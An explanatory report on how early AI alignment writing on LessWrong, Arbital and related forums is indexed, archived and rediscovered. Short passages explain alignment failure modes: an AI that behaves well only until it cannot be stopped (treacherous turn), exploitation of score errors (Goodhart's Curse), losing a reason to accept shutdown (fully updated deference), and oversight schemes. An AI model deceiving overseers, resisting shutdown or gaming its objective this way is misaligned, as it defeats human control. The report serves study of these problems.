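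Authors can do some of this themselves. Zotero, a free reference manager, has a category for blog posts, so citing one takes a minute or two of typing. For getting into Scholar, a PDF export might actually be the more useful feature. Google Scholar tells individual authors to put a PDF on their own website, with a large title, the authors' names directly below it and a reference list at the end, and to link to it from a page of publications. Its crawler should then find the paper within several weeks. An academic who posts on the Alignment Forum could do that today without waiting for the site. (Posting to arXiv is another way into most of these indexes, though it asks more of the author.)

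### DOIs for blog posts

Blog posts can enter the citation system without becoming papers, as those in Rogue Scholar do. Martin Fenner launched this archive for science blogs in 2023, and it now holds more than 50,000 posts, according to Front Matter's *Rogue Scholar supports Crossref schema 5.5* (2026).

The service works from a blog's feed, the machine-readable list of posts that news readers use. It collects each post's text and details, stores a copy, makes the text searchable and registers a DOI with Crossref. Its records can also note different versions of an edited post. Crossref uses the service for its own blog, after its staff tried registering posts by hand and found the work slow and easy to get wrong.

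Crossref had no separate category for blog posts until July 2026, and Rogue Scholar had been registering them under the same general type as preprints. The new category lets software tell the two apart and format citations correctly. According to *Schema 5.5 now available*, Crossref still expects such content to be on a "stewarded host platform", whose operator takes responsibility for keeping it available.

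Rogue Scholar can also find citations from before a post had a DOI. It fully launched citation tracking in August 2025, after a six-month trial. According to the announcement, excerpted in the Open Access Tracking Project's *Rogue Scholar citation tracking launches to production* (2025), Crossref matches a plain web address in a reference list to the post's DOI. *Open Access News*, a blog that ran from 2003 to 2010, joined the archive only in 2025, and Crossref found 22 citations to its posts in the scholarly literature. If the logit lens post received a DOI, the same method could recover many of the papers that cited it by web address.

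The 22 citations show that the tracking works, but not that DOIs brought the blog any new readers, since authors had found and cited those posts without DOIs. According to the announcement, scholarly papers rarely cite blog posts, more because of habit than any technical obstacle.

For alignment writing, the main difficulty is probably permission. Rogue Scholar requires a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse the text as long as they credit the author. LessWrong's users appear to keep the copyright in what they write, so the site could not apply that licence to its whole archive without each author's agreement, and some early authors may be hard to reach. A researcher with a personal blog can decide alone. Once Crossref has the record, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar can pick it up, but Google Scholar still has to crawl the page and may leave it out. A DOI also doesn't help a post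 meet the entry rules of Scopus or Web of Science.

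## Can a reader find an old idea by searching the forums themselves?

A reader who suspects that an idea is somewhere on LessWrong can search the site itself instead of Google Scholar, and will probably find the post if they know its title or an unusual phrase from it. If people now call the idea something else, finding it depends on whether a volunteer has connected the two names. Arguments made in comments are even harder to find.

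### Search, tags and links

LessWrong's search bar matches the words a reader enters and groups the results by type, such as posts, comments and wikitags. The Alignment Forum has much the same tools.

Wikitags are the main alternative to search. According to LessWrong's 2020 *Tagging FAQ*, they are meant to keep old posts in use so that writers can build on what others have said. Any user can tag any post. Adding a tag counts as a vote that it is relevant, other users can vote for or against it, and the tag stays on as long as the total is positive. Each tag's page lists its posts with the most relevant first.

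In August 2020, *Tagging Progress at 100%* announced that volunteers had put at least one tag on every LessWrong post with more than 25 karma, the site's net vote score. But one tag may not narrow a search much. By August 2026, the "AI" tag had 20,017 posts. Narrower tags are more useful, and many early alignment ideas have one. There are 52 posts under updateless decision theory, 72 under iterated amplification, 40 under gradient hacking and 11 under UDASSA. The logit lens has no tag, so a reader browsing for it would have to start with a broader one, such as interpretability, which has 1,493 posts.

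Wei Dai's 1999 message about UDASSA cannot be one of those 11 posts, because users can tag only posts on the site, though an editor can link to outside material from the tag's description. The FAQ recommends creating a tag only when there are at least three good posts for it, preferably by two or more authors. This keeps the list manageable, but forgotten ideas often won't qualify because nobody followed them up. Since 2025, users have also been able to create wiki pages that are not tags, and these could cover such ideas.

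The upkeep is uneven. The August 2026 list has one tag called "Information theory", with 91 posts, and another called "Information Theory", with 159.

Readers can also follow links. A sequence puts posts in reading order, which helps when an argument runs over several of them. They can also go backwards from a post to the posts and comments that link to it. GreaterWrong's copy of *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the February 2025 announcement of the import, lists three posts and a comment that link to it, even though the comment had a score of only 2. A reader of Dai's first post on updateless decision theory could use these kinds of links to find the later repair.

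| Finding aid | What the reader gets | Does it cover comments? |
|---|---|---|
| Site search | Pages containing the words typed | Yes |
| Wikitags | An explanation, a list of posts, or both | Only if an editor links to one |
| Concepts page | Wikitags, with the best-liked first | No |
| Sequences | Posts in reading order | No |
| Annual review | The best posts of one year | Only reviews of those posts |
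| Links back to a page | Later writing that refers to it | Yes, on GreaterWrong |
| Author's profile | Everything that person has written | Yes |

### "Context disaster" and "misgeneralization"

"Context disaster" is Arbital's name for a problem with testing AI systems. Developers watch an AI while it is weak, see it behave well and conclude that it is safe. When it becomes more capable, the same way of making decisions leads to terrible results. In one example from *Context disaster*, an AI's goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, its best method is to make people happy. Once it can build things out of individual molecules, it can produce far more "smiles" by filling the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

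Arbital also gives a semi-formal version. Let U be the score the AI tries to maximize and V a measure of what people value. The option with the highest expected U has a positive expected V when the AI has few options, but a negative expected V when it has many.

*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* includes this article in a short list of recommended reading and notes that the problem would now be called "misgeneralization". The newer term appears in machine-learning papers such as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where it describes an agent that keeps its abilities in an unfamiliar situation but pursues the wrong goal. The agent might still avoid obstacles skilfully, for example, while heading to the wrong place.

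That note is in the announcement, not in the article. The word "misgeneralization" doesn't appear in the text of *Context disaster* on the Alignment Forum or in the older copy on the Arbital mirror. Both still include a footnote with a request for readers to suggest a better name. Someone who searches for that exact word could therefore find the announcement and miss the article it recommends.

The two terms also differ slightly in meaning. Arbital's term covers cases where the AI had the wrong goal all along and behaved well only until nobody could stop it. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls this a "treacherous turn", and it is a stretch to call it misgeneralization, since the AI is deceiving people on purpose. LessWrong's "Treacherous Turn" and "Distributional Shifts" tags have 19 posts each. The 433 posts under "Inner Alignment" are also relevant, since LessWrong's *Inner Alignment*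 describes systems whose capabilities carry over to new situations but whose objectives don't. No tag in the August 2026 list has "misgeneralization" in its name. A newcomer might know only one of the five or more terms needed for a thorough search.

Suppose, for example, that LessWrong has ten relevant pages. Seven contain the word "misgeneralization", and the other three, all older, use only "context disaster". An exact search for "misgeneralization" will find at most seven of the ten, and better ranking cannot help because the other three don't contain the word. A search for "context disaster" would find those three, but a reader who doesn't know the older term has no reason to try it.

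Now suppose an editor creates a concept page, gives both names in its description and tags all ten pages. A search for either name finds the concept page, which links to all ten. Even if the editor tags only eight, the reader has learned the older term and can use it to search for the missing two.

LessWrong recommends this repair to its volunteers. If people might search for a concept under several names, the editor should put all of them in the description so that the search bar finds the page. Some editors also put the old name in the title, as in the tag "Squiggle Maximizer (formerly 'Paperclip maximizer')", so that a reader who knows either name can spot it.

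Adding the word "misgeneralization" to the article on context disasters would take about a minute. The LessWrong team holds edits of the better Arbital pages to a higher standard, especially where a page is in one author's voice. But wiki pages can now have "lenses", alternative versions that appear as tabs, so somebody could write a lens in current vocabulary and leave the original text alone.

A plain summary can also help readers find a post with an unhelpful title. LessWrong has a page that summarizes its posts from 2008, one by one. The post "But There's Still A Chance, Right?" is about treating a minuscule probability as if it were still worth attention. Its summary includes the word "probability", which is missing from the title.

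All of this depends on people, who can be slow. According to an edit note on LessWrong, a volunteer added a batch of "new important tags" to the Concepts page one Christmas, probably in 2022. The batch included gradient hacking, a term then about three years old.

### How votes treat old and technical posts

LessWrong's front page favors new posts with many votes, so most posts get most of their attention in the first week or two. A post's vote total still affects who sees it years later. The total depends on how many people read the post as well as how good they thought it was.

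Older posts may be at a disadvantage here. A commenter on *Tagging Progress at 100%* pointed out that old posts with very active discussions might never have reached 25 karma, the cutoff for the 2020 tagging drive. The commenter asked for a second drive to cover every post with at least 30 or 50 comments. According to LessWrong, a vote's strength also depends on the voter's own karma, so a few established users can outweigh a larger number of newcomers.

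Few readers can tell whether a highly technical post, such as a proof about idealized agents, is correct, so few vote on it. A low score may only mean that the audience was small.

Relevance votes are supposed to correct for popularity. On the EA Forum's forecasting tag, for example, a forecasting newsletter ranked above a more popular post about grants, according to a comment on *What norms about tagging should the EA Forum have?* But most posts on a tag page seem to have only one relevance vote, usually from whoever added the tag, so many posts tie and the ranking does little to separate central posts from marginal ones.

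LessWrong's annual review gives older posts a second chance at attention. Each winter, users vote on posts that are at least a year old, and the site highlights the winners. *Are we full of bullshit?*, the announcement of the round that began in December 2025, describes the rules. A post needs positive votes from at least two people to reach a month of discussion, and at least one written review to reach the final vote. Each voter has 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them, with a vote of strength 1 using one point and a vote of strength 9 using 45.

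*Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024. Of these, 671 were nominated, 196 had both a review and a positive vote total, and 50 (about 1% of the year's posts) entered the "Best of LessWrong" collection. The round had 363 voters and 94 reviewers. The results post singles out Vanessa Kosoy, a theoretical alignment researcher, for reviewing different kinds of posts from the other reviewers, so a technical post's chances may depend on whether one or two particular people take part.

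For early alignment theory, the starting date is the bigger limitation. The first review covered posts from 2018, and each round covers a single year, so nothing written before 2018 has ever been eligible, including Dai's 2009 post on updateless decision theory.

### The 2025 argument over the Concepts page

The Concepts page is LessWrong's index of wikitags. The team redesigned it for the Arbital import and began ordering it by "likes", which readers can give to any wiki page. A reader's like carries the same weight as their strong vote. If a page has several lenses, its position depends on the highest-scoring one.

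A commenter on *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* objected that ranking pages by likes buried some heavily used tags because nobody had written a good article for them. For example, "Rationality Quotes" had 136 posts but no likes, and took many clicks to reach. The commenter wanted to see what kinds of writing the site contained, and suggested ranking by (k + 10) × (t + 10), where k is a page's karma from likes and t is its number of tagged posts. They admitted that readers would find this order hard to understand.

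A member of the team replied that having many posts should not by itself put a tag near the top. They preferred to rely on people's judgment, since anyone who thought a page deserved more attention could like it. They also acknowledged that much of the karma so far came from two people who had gone through the pages, themselves and Ben Pace. At that stage, the order mostly reflected the taste of two staff members, although other readers could change it.

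The proposed formula would have been worse for the old alignment articles than ordering by likes, which at least gives a good article on an obscure idea a chance of ranking high. "Rationality Quotes" would have scored 10 × 146, or 1,460. Most of the Arbital pages were imported as wiki pages, not tags, so they have no tagged posts, and such a page would have needed 136 karma to match that score.

The commenter was right about browsing, however. A person checking whether LessWrong has ever covered a topic needs a complete list in a predictable order, though likes are a reasonable guide for someone who wants a good introduction. GreaterWrong still lists every tag alphabetically with its number of posts, and a reader can search that page for a word in the browser.

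### Arguments in comment threads

A comment has no title or tags of its own, and it cannot be part of a sequence. A reply may not even name the idea it is about, because the post above already has. For example, a reply beginning "This fails when the agent can predict its own choice" might be the best objection to a theory without containing the theory's name.

Readers can usually find an idea in a comment only by opening the right post and scrolling. That doesn't help if the discussion has moved away from the post's subject. During the 2020 tagging drive, one participant thought several posts were worth tagging more for their comments than for the posts themselves. A tag can lead readers to such a post, but it doesn't show which of perhaps 100 comments to read.

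Filtering by votes also removes a much larger share of comments than of posts. *I built a semantic search engine for LessWrong* collected everything with at least 5 karma, a total of 36,220 posts and 289,721 comments. That is roughly four-fifths of the posts and a third of the comments in the full copy of the site from May 2026. Many of the missing comments are surely trivial, but a careful correction deep in an old thread could easily have had only two or three readers, and so too few votes to be included.

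The site deliberately keeps comments on wiki pages in the background. A reader who wanted to dispute an imported Arbital article found that the comment button replaced the article with a discussion page, which asked for questions and proposed changes. A team member agreed that the page's wording was too narrow, but thought comments should be less prominent on wiki pages than on posts because many of them go out of date. That is reasonable for complaints about typos, but it also means that someone can read the article without seeing the best argument against it.

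The annual review is better in this respect, because its reviews are themselves comments. Whenever LessWrong highlights a winning post, it also shows any critical review of that post with at least 10 karma. For example, one of the leading posts on AI control from an earlier round appears with a critic's counterargument beside it.

It also helps to know who made the argument. In *Benito's Shortform Feed*, Benito announced an addition to profile pages that shows a small diamond for every post and comment the person has written. Hovering over a diamond brings up the text. The display starts with up to 250 posts and 500 comments, and a button shows the rest. Checking a prolific author's writing this way would take a long time, but the display includes comments that few people voted for.

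A reader who doesn't know how an old idea was worded has to guess search terms. A commenter on *Semantic search over every LessWrong post* calls the current search methods "quite imprecise" for working out how a new idea relates to old ones. The post announces a tool that searches by meaning instead, but the tool covers only posts.

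## What happened to the writing on Arbital and other discontinued sites?

Most of Arbital's public writing survived and has been on LessWrong since February 2025. For several years before that, it depended on a failing website and volunteers' copies. LessWrong's old wiki and the Agent Foundations Forum also kept most of their text when they were moved. There is much less evidence that many people find or read the surviving pages.

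### How Arbital began and ended

Yudkowsky pitched the idea that became Arbital to Alexei Andreev, a programmer, around the summer of 2014. Andreev (2018), in *Arbital postmortem*, recalls looking into earlier projects of the same kind, finding nearly all of them dead, and saying no. In January 2015, after failing to find a better startup idea, Andreev said yes. Yudkowsky designed the product and Andreev wrote the code. (Yudkowsky and two later team members reviewed the postmortem, but Andreev warns that some of its dates are fuzzy.)

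The founders hoped Arbital would succeed Wikipedia. They thought of a Wikipedia article as a list of facts about a subject, whereas an Arbital page would teach one concept. Authors marked which concepts each page taught and which it required, so that the software could string pages together into a short course for each reader. Suppose a page on Bayes' rule required odds and logarithms. Someone who already knew logarithms would get the page on odds and then the main page, while someone new to both would get three pages. The team spent a long time on this feature, with only about 30 pages to test it on.

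Arbital's team mainly wanted to explain AI safety, but in 2016 they put mathematics first because they thought a site about AI safety, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would not win wide acceptance. Andreev found that almost nobody would write the intuitive explanations of mathematics that almost everyone wanted to read. At its height the site had about a dozen regular writers and between 50 and 200 readers a day, most of whom came from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem.

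One person the team had asked to write about mathematics explained in the comments why they had written almost nothing. On Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, they could clear up a particular person's confusion and be thanked for it, whereas an Arbital page had no particular reader, and whether it made sense could depend on other people's pages that they hadn't checked. An early organizer of the Czech Wikipedia added that Wikipedia relies on a dedicated community with its own hierarchy and rewards, and saw almost no planning for such a community in Arbital.

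The team switched to online debate in late 2016. Bloggers would write on Arbital and create a separate page for each important claim, where readers could record how likely they thought it was. Other posts could reuse that page, so arguments about the claim would collect in one place. In *Arbital as single conversational locus* (alexei and Eric B, 2016), Andreev and a colleague complained that a single debate was happening in dozens of places, each with only some of the relevant claims. They guessed that LessWrong would eventually become an archive and Arbital its official replacement. Their article is now a wiki page on LessWrong.

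The attempt to host online debate also failed. Andreev burned out at the start of 2017 and came back convinced that most people would not do extra work to improve online discussion. The other two engineers, who wanted to continue, left. *What's up with Arbital?* (Andreev, 2017) announced that the next version would be a blogging platform, but Andreev gave up on that by the end of the year. The postmortem appeared on 30 January 2018, according to LessWrong's *Postmortems & Retrospectives*. By then Andreev was closing the company and handing its software to MIRI.

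The founders seem to disagree about what went wrong. Andreev thinks they should have recruited users much earlier. In a reply to the postmortem, someone who appears to be Yudkowsky points to missing features. The design included incentives for writers, but the team ran out of time before building them, and he had never expected the unfinished versions to attract many people. Andreev estimates that the team built about 15% of what Yudkowsky had described, so Arbital's failure is a poor test of the full design. It is better evidence that good software isn't enough to get volunteers to write good explanations, because the team kept meeting people who praised the idea and then wrote nothing.

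Arbital's alignment pages were hard to come across even while Yudkowsky was adding to them. One commenter on the postmortem searched Google for LessWrong posts that linked to Arbital and found none. Another replied that one of their posts did link to it, but that they had found Yudkowsky's pages by accident, through a remark on the Agent Foundations Forum.

The software also hindered Arbital's aim of gathering scattered arguments in one place. Pages could take up to 30 seconds to load, and one reader described a blank page for about ten seconds, then a frozen browser for another ten. Readers could only propose comments on someone else's blog post, and the blog's owner decided whether to publish them. One reader, seeing no box to type in, replied to an Arbital post on Facebook instead.

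### What Arbital held

Yudkowsky wrote about 250,000 words on Arbital, mostly on alignment, according to the LessWrong team's estimate in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. That is about the length of 190 average LessWrong posts. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote a guide to logarithms, and volunteers such as Patrick Stevens contributed a lot of material on abstract algebra. Arbital also hosted copies of Paul Christiano's AI control posts.

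*The Tree of AI Alignment on Arbital*, a LessWrong page that reconstructs Arbital's outline of the subject, has well over a hundred entries. Many of them name one way a plan for safe AI could fail and explain it with an example.

"Goodhart's Curse" is one such entry, about an AI that maximizes a score, U, that only approximates what people value, V. Searching for the highest U tends to select the options where U overstates V the most. Suppose ten plans are all worth 5, but errors in the AI's scoring spread its estimates from 2 to 9. The AI picks the plan it rated 9 and gets 5. With millions of plans to choose from, some errors will be much larger, and the top-rated plan might be terrible.

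Another entry, the "problem of fully updated deference", is an objection to a popular idea for keeping an AI under control. The idea is to make the AI unsure of its goal and tell it that people know more about that goal than it does, so that it has a reason to let them switch it off. But once the AI has learned everything it can from people about the goal, it no longer expects them to tell it anything useful and loses that reason, even though it may still be wrong about the goal, for instance because its designers described it badly.

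Some of Arbital's content was much less polished, including stubs and links to pages nobody had written. A volunteer mirror's index of Arbital pages still includes a test page, made for trying out the editor, that ends in random typing.

### Decay, and the copies volunteers made

By early 2025, nobody could register on Arbital or log in to an existing account, so authors could not correct their own articles. Pages loaded slowly or not at all.

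Long before that, in 2019, a volunteer, emmab, released a copy of the site in *Arbital Scrape* after finding the original "unusably slow and hard to search". Readers could download the copy as plain web pages and open them offline, although the software that displays the mathematics still needed a connection. Patrick Stevens, the algebra contributor, was grateful. About a year earlier, Stevens had asked the Arbital team for a copy of the data, and they had replied that it was too difficult.

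The first copy of Arbital was missing some pages, including Yudkowsky's introductory dialogue on Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible computer program. The dialogue's address on Arbital itself gave only an error at the time. A reader noticed the dialogue was missing and posted a reminder. In *Arbital Scrape V2*, emmab announced the next version, which had working links between pages and restored the missing pages, including the dialogue. The page might easily have stayed missing if no one had looked for it. LessWrong's editors later put the dialogue on their list of the best Arbital writing.

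The copy also kept information about the pages. For example, its record for the page titled "Arbital" gives the edit number, 33, and lists the 25 users who liked the page. A historian could use such records to work out who was reading the site, although likes are a rough measure.

The volunteers didn't have to ask dozens of contributors for permission to republish Arbital's text, because its Creative Commons licence lets anyone do so if they credit the authors and keep the same terms. Copies went up at two other addresses. The one run by GreaterWrong loads quickly and has its own index page, Arbital's *AI alignment*. A member of the LessWrong team called it a really good resource for linking, but noted that it lacked many of Arbital's features, such as switching between alternative explanations and voting on claims.

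### What the 2025 import moved and rebuilt

The LessWrong team worked with MIRI to bring Arbital's public content onto LessWrong. The import did not include anything written on the private sites that Arbital had let groups set up. The team had redesigned LessWrong's wiki pages a few weeks earlier, partly to find bugs before the import.

The LessWrong team rebuilt some of Arbital's unusual features for the whole site and kept others only as fixed parts of the old Arbital pages.

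| Feature | What it does | After the import |
|---|---|---|
| Lenses | Show different explanations of a concept as tabs | Rebuilt for all wiki pages |
| Summaries | Appear when a reader hovers over a link | Rebuilt, with more than one allowed per page |
| Redlinks | Mark a concept that has no page yet | Rebuilt |
| Claims | Let readers give a probability for a statement | Rebuilt |
| Likes | Show readers' approval of a page | Rebuilt, and used to order the Concepts page |
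| Paths | Lead a reader through pages in order | Read-only, on imported pages |
| Prerequisites | List what a page requires | Read-only, on imported pages |
| Page speeds and relationships | Mark a page's pace and its links to other pages | Read-only, on imported pages |

Lenses are meant to solve an old problem with wikis. Someone who knows a subject well may want to rewrite a page completely, but the previous author often defends the existing version and asks for the changes to be undone. With lenses, the newcomer can write a separate version instead. Readers like the version they prefer, and the most-liked one comes first. A member of the LessWrong team hoped this would also stop pages from reading as if a committee had written them.

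Claims brought back interactive predictions inside LessWrong posts. The earlier version ran on a service from Ought, a research organization. When Ought shut down that service, the LessWrong team saved the existing questions and answers but could not let anyone add new ones. A post can lose a working feature like this even if its text and address stay the same.

Paths and prerequisites were central to the original plan for Arbital, but they fared worst. Readers can still see the ones made on Arbital, but nobody can create more for new pages, so an article written on LessWrong today cannot be added to one of the old courses. The choice is understandable given how much trouble the feature had caused its first developers.

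The text seems to have been imported mostly intact. A reader found errors in the article on category theory, where plural words had apparently become singular because the import replaced the link text with the linked page's title. Another reported a broken link, which the team fixed.

The team also planned to redirect old arbital.com links to the matching LessWrong pages. Yudkowsky had to sign off first, and getting his approval might have required substantial changes to the site's features and interface. The team hoped to finish within a few weeks but didn't promise a date. Their announcement describes the redirect as a future step, so it doesn't show whether old links now work.

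The redirect matters because years of writing on other sites links to the old addresses. In the comments on Andreev's postmortem, a parent who learned Bayes' rule from Arbital with their daughter gives the arbital.com link so that others can do the same. Without a redirect, a reader who follows that link has to know that Arbital moved to LessWrong, or think of searching for the title, to find the page.

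### Has anyone read the "lost" articles?

To help readers find the imported pages, the LessWrong team chose the ones they thought most engaging and valuable and put them in order. They published the list first as a wiki page and then, "to ensure visibility", as a post called *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*.

The list started with about twenty pages and had 38 entries in two tiers when it was published. The first tier has the pages that are best to read, such as those on corrigibility (whether an AI lets people correct it) and "context disaster". The second has articles that took just as much effort to write but are harder or of narrower interest. One article, on the properties of advanced agents, appears in both.

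The few people on the team ordered the pages by hand, using their own taste and the reactions of paid test readers, and made sure that nothing important came before its prerequisites. Everyone got the same reading order, whereas Arbital's software was supposed to produce one automatically for each reader.

According to a footnote to the post, neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI endorsed the selection or the order. The list shows what LessWrong's editors found worth reading in 2025, and Yudkowsky might have chosen quite differently. It also covers only part of Arbital's alignment material, so readers who rely on it alone will miss a lot.

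There is little evidence that people have read the pages since then. GreaterWrong's copy of the import announcement showed 208 points, a respectable score. LessWrong's editors also "curated" the announcement, which means they recommended it to the whole site and emailed it to subscribers. The editor who curated it reported understanding even familiar ideas more clearly after reading the pages, but the team was promoting its own project. In at least one subscriber's copy of the email, every article link was broken because the addresses left out the site's name.

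Later writers have made some use of the pages. *[Intro to AI Alignment] 0. Overview and Foundations*, the start of a LessWrong series for newcomers, refers doubtful readers to the imported page on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. The team wanted this kind of use, but this is a single link to one of the best-known pages. The points and praise went mostly to the list, and the announcements give no visitor numbers for the articles themselves. Academic citations would also be hard to count, because an author could cite the same article at arbital.com, on LessWrong or on either mirror.

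### The old wiki and two forum moves

LessWrong had its own wiki within weeks of opening. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates it to 12 March 2009. A commenter on *wiki.lesswrong.com is live* asked where a newcomer arriving three years later would even start, and thought a well-organized wiki would be easier to search and use than a growing pile of posts.

The wiki ran on separate software until September 2020, when the LessWrong team began moving it into the site's new tagging system. Ruby's *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki* reports that 76 pages became new tags and 111 were merged with existing tags. The rest of the more than 500 pages became wiki pages that users cannot apply to posts. For the merged pages, the team copied over the old revision history, and volunteers then combined the two texts by hand.

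One person had gone through about 600 pages deciding what to keep, and admitted that there were bound to be mistakes. A reader soon pointed out that a page on adversarial processes had no counterpart on the new site, and the team agreed to import it. Parts of the old wiki are still readable at a separate address, including a LessWrong Wiki index that lists the posts of 2008 next to the concepts they discuss. For example, it lists "Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality" with four or five ideas that a reader could not guess from the title.

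The forum itself had moved to new software in 2017–2018. Users had told the team that keeping links from other sites working mattered most, and the team used the old site's visitor statistics to find every address people were using. This seems to have worked well: the old-style address of *About Less Wrong* (Yudkowsky, 2009), a post from the site's first month, still led to it in 2026. The post describes parts of the site that no longer exist. When a reader suggested updating it, another replied that it was there to avoid deleting old things.

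Links inside the site also depended on this work. In the discussion of Andreev's 2017 update, several answers are little more than old-format links to other comments. If one of those links breaks, readers lose the answer, even though the comment containing the link is preserved.

A user noticed that old polls had vanished from the new site, along with their questions and results, and worried about what else might be missing. The team planned to keep several backups of the original database but did not promise to publish them, because they also contained private messages and email addresses. A version without the private material would have let outsiders check what the move had lost.

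The Agent Foundations Forum was the simplest to move. Its posts went into the Alignment Forum, and their old addresses were redirected. Andreev regrets not trying to bring that forum onto Arbital, which badly needed the users it would have supplied. If the forum had moved there, its posts would have been left on a deteriorating site and would have had to be saved with the rest of Arbital's content.

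| Site | What happened to it | What survived | What was lost or frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbital | Imported into LessWrong, 2025 | Public pages and several features | Ability to make new paths; private sites not covered |
| LessWrong Wiki | Merged into LessWrong's tags, 2020 | More than 500 pages, with revision history for merged ones | At least one page missed at first |
| LessWrong's first software | Replaced, 2017–2018 | Posts, comments and old links | Polls and their results |
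| Agent Foundations Forum | Absorbed by the Alignment Forum, 2018 | Posts and old links | No reported loss of posts |

All four sites had successors run by people who cared about the old material and could access the data. When the author of a personal blog loses interest, there may be no one who cares about the old posts or can access the data.

### Link rot, and what copies can do about it

Web pages disappear too often to rely on them staying online. *When Online Content Disappears*, a 2024 Pew Research Center report, examined a sample of nearly a million web pages saved between 2013 and 2023 and found that 38% of those from 2013 were no longer available by October 2023. At that rate, a blog post from 2013 with ten links would have about four dead ones. The share of dead links in alignment posts could be lower, since people tend to link to pages that somebody maintains, and many of the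 links in these posts go to LessWrong.

Web pages cited in academic papers also disappear. *Scholarly Context Not Found* (Martin Klein and colleagues, 2014) examined more than 3.5 million scientific articles and the ordinary web pages they cited. In about one in five articles, a later reader could no longer recover everything the author had linked to. Among articles that cited any such pages, the figure was seven in ten. Citing a blog post in a journal therefore does little to preserve the post.

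The simplest protection is to check links regularly. Gwern Branwen's *Archiving URLs* describes a program that checks every link on gwern.net once a month and reports the ones that fail. An author who learns of a dead link quickly has a better chance of finding a copy, for instance in a search engine's cache. A link checker can miss a site that is only partly broken. In its slow years, Arbital often sent a nearly blank page first and the article many seconds later, which a checker would probably have counted as a success.

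A safer approach is to copy pages before links to them break. Gwern's site also hosts copies of pages it links to, including Andreev's postmortem. If LessWrong disappeared, a reader of gwern.net could still open the postmortem. Hosting copies takes storage and causes some trouble with copyright, which is probably why few bloggers do it.

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, preserves pages from across the web. Its Wayback Machine stores dated copies, so a reader can also see what a post said before its author edited it. Coverage is uneven, particularly for discussions. The Archive's crawler may never have visited a page, or may have visited before the best reply appeared. It can also miss comments that load only when someone clicks a button, which may be most of the thread on a busy forum.

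Site owners can also block archivists. In August 2025 the software developer Simon Willison relayed a report that Reddit would block the Internet Archive from nearly everything except its front page, after AI companies had taken Reddit's data from the Archive. In November 2023 a LessWrong reader who wanted to browse the site offline reported in the post *Why is LessWrong blocking wget and curl scrape* that it had refused requests from two common download programs. Copies of all LessWrong's public posts have since become available as datasets, which has mostly solved this problem.

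Homemade archiving tools break as well. *(ARCHIVED) obscraper* is a program for downloading posts from Overcoming Bias, the blog from which LessWrong grew. By February 2023, the blog had moved to Substack, a newsletter platform, and the move broke the program. Anyone who had already downloaded the posts still has their copy.

A preserved page can still be very hard to find. The Wayback Machine works best for readers who already have the page's address, and is little help to those who remember only the argument or have never heard of it. The plain copies of Arbital are easier to search, because search engines can read them and they include indexes with one-line summaries of many pages. LessWrong is easier still, because its search bar and tags cover the imported articles alongside everything else. A newer name for an old idea appears in these copies only if somebody adds it.

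The messages on the SL4 mailing list never went offline. When Ngo asked in 2021 for a version that was easier to read, a volunteer wrote a short program to download the messages one by one and join them into a single file. The download was only half finished when the volunteer had to switch off the computer for the night.

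## What has it cost that these ideas are hard to find?

Most of the early writing still exists, so any harm now comes from people not finding it. They might repeat earlier work, or publish an idea without crediting the person who had it first. They might also judge the field without seeing its main arguments. All of this has probably happened, but the documented cases are few and mostly small, and poor indexing was not always the cause.

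### Repeated work

*Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) is the clearest case of repeated work. It addressed the problem that people are too slow to approve every decision of a fast automated system. David Manheim later called the paper poorly researched in a LessWrong comment. He wrote that he had not realized work by Paul Christiano and others had already superseded it, and that in retrospect he should not have put it on arXiv.

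The paper proposes that people set limits within which the system can act freely, and adjust those limits at human speed. One example is software that bans propaganda accounts. Attackers could feed it misleading examples until it bans the accounts they choose. A statistical check for sudden changes in the bots' behavior could make the software stop and wait for a person, or keep the suspicious data out of its training. Manheim wrote that he knew of no such system. His 13 references include a talk by Yudkowsky but nothing by Christiano.

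Manheim doesn't say which texts he had missed. The nearest match seems to be *Human in counterfactual loop*, a short piece by Christiano that was once on Arbital. It describes an AI that consults a person on a random selection of the occasions when it needs human feedback, about one in 100,000. Otherwise it predicts what the person would have said and acts on that prediction. A system that needed feedback a million times a day would consult people about ten times. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* describes a $50,000 grant to Christiano for research on the same idea.

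The two texts address the same problem but solve it differently. Christiano's system could catch a bad decision that looks statistically normal, as long as it can predict that a person would object. Manheim's doesn't need to predict human judgment, so it would have been easier to build in 2018. If this is the text Manheim had in mind, "superseded" seems a bit harsh, and he missed a comparison that would have improved the paper. He also already had ties to the community, having discussed Goodhart's law with one of the forum's main theorists and written a paper with him.

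A second case concerns "surrogate goals", a proposed defense against extortion. In Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice worries that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She therefore changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob now threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but nobody dies if Bob carries out his threat.

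In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an Arbital page last edited in December 2017, Yudkowsky considers the same trick with a piece of paper instead of the sphere. The piece of paper has a particular long number written on it, and the AI regards the existence of such a piece of paper as the worst thing that could happen. Yudkowsky wanted protection from accidents as well as extortion. If a fault reversed the AI's goals, it would fill the universe with these pieces of paper instead of whatever people fear most.

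Yudkowsky described the trick and then rejected it. An AI that examined its own goals would realize that people might make the paper only because it hates the paper, so it would remove that dislike from any successor it built. As a possible repair, he suggested picking something harmless that would occasionally happen anyway, so that the AI had an ordinary reason to keep preventing it.

Both texts have the same central idea, but their authors disagree about whether it works. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals there in 2016, in unpublished work, and Yudkowsky "independently considered" something similar. An older version of the page said "independently proposed", which was less accurate because Yudkowsky rejected the idea.

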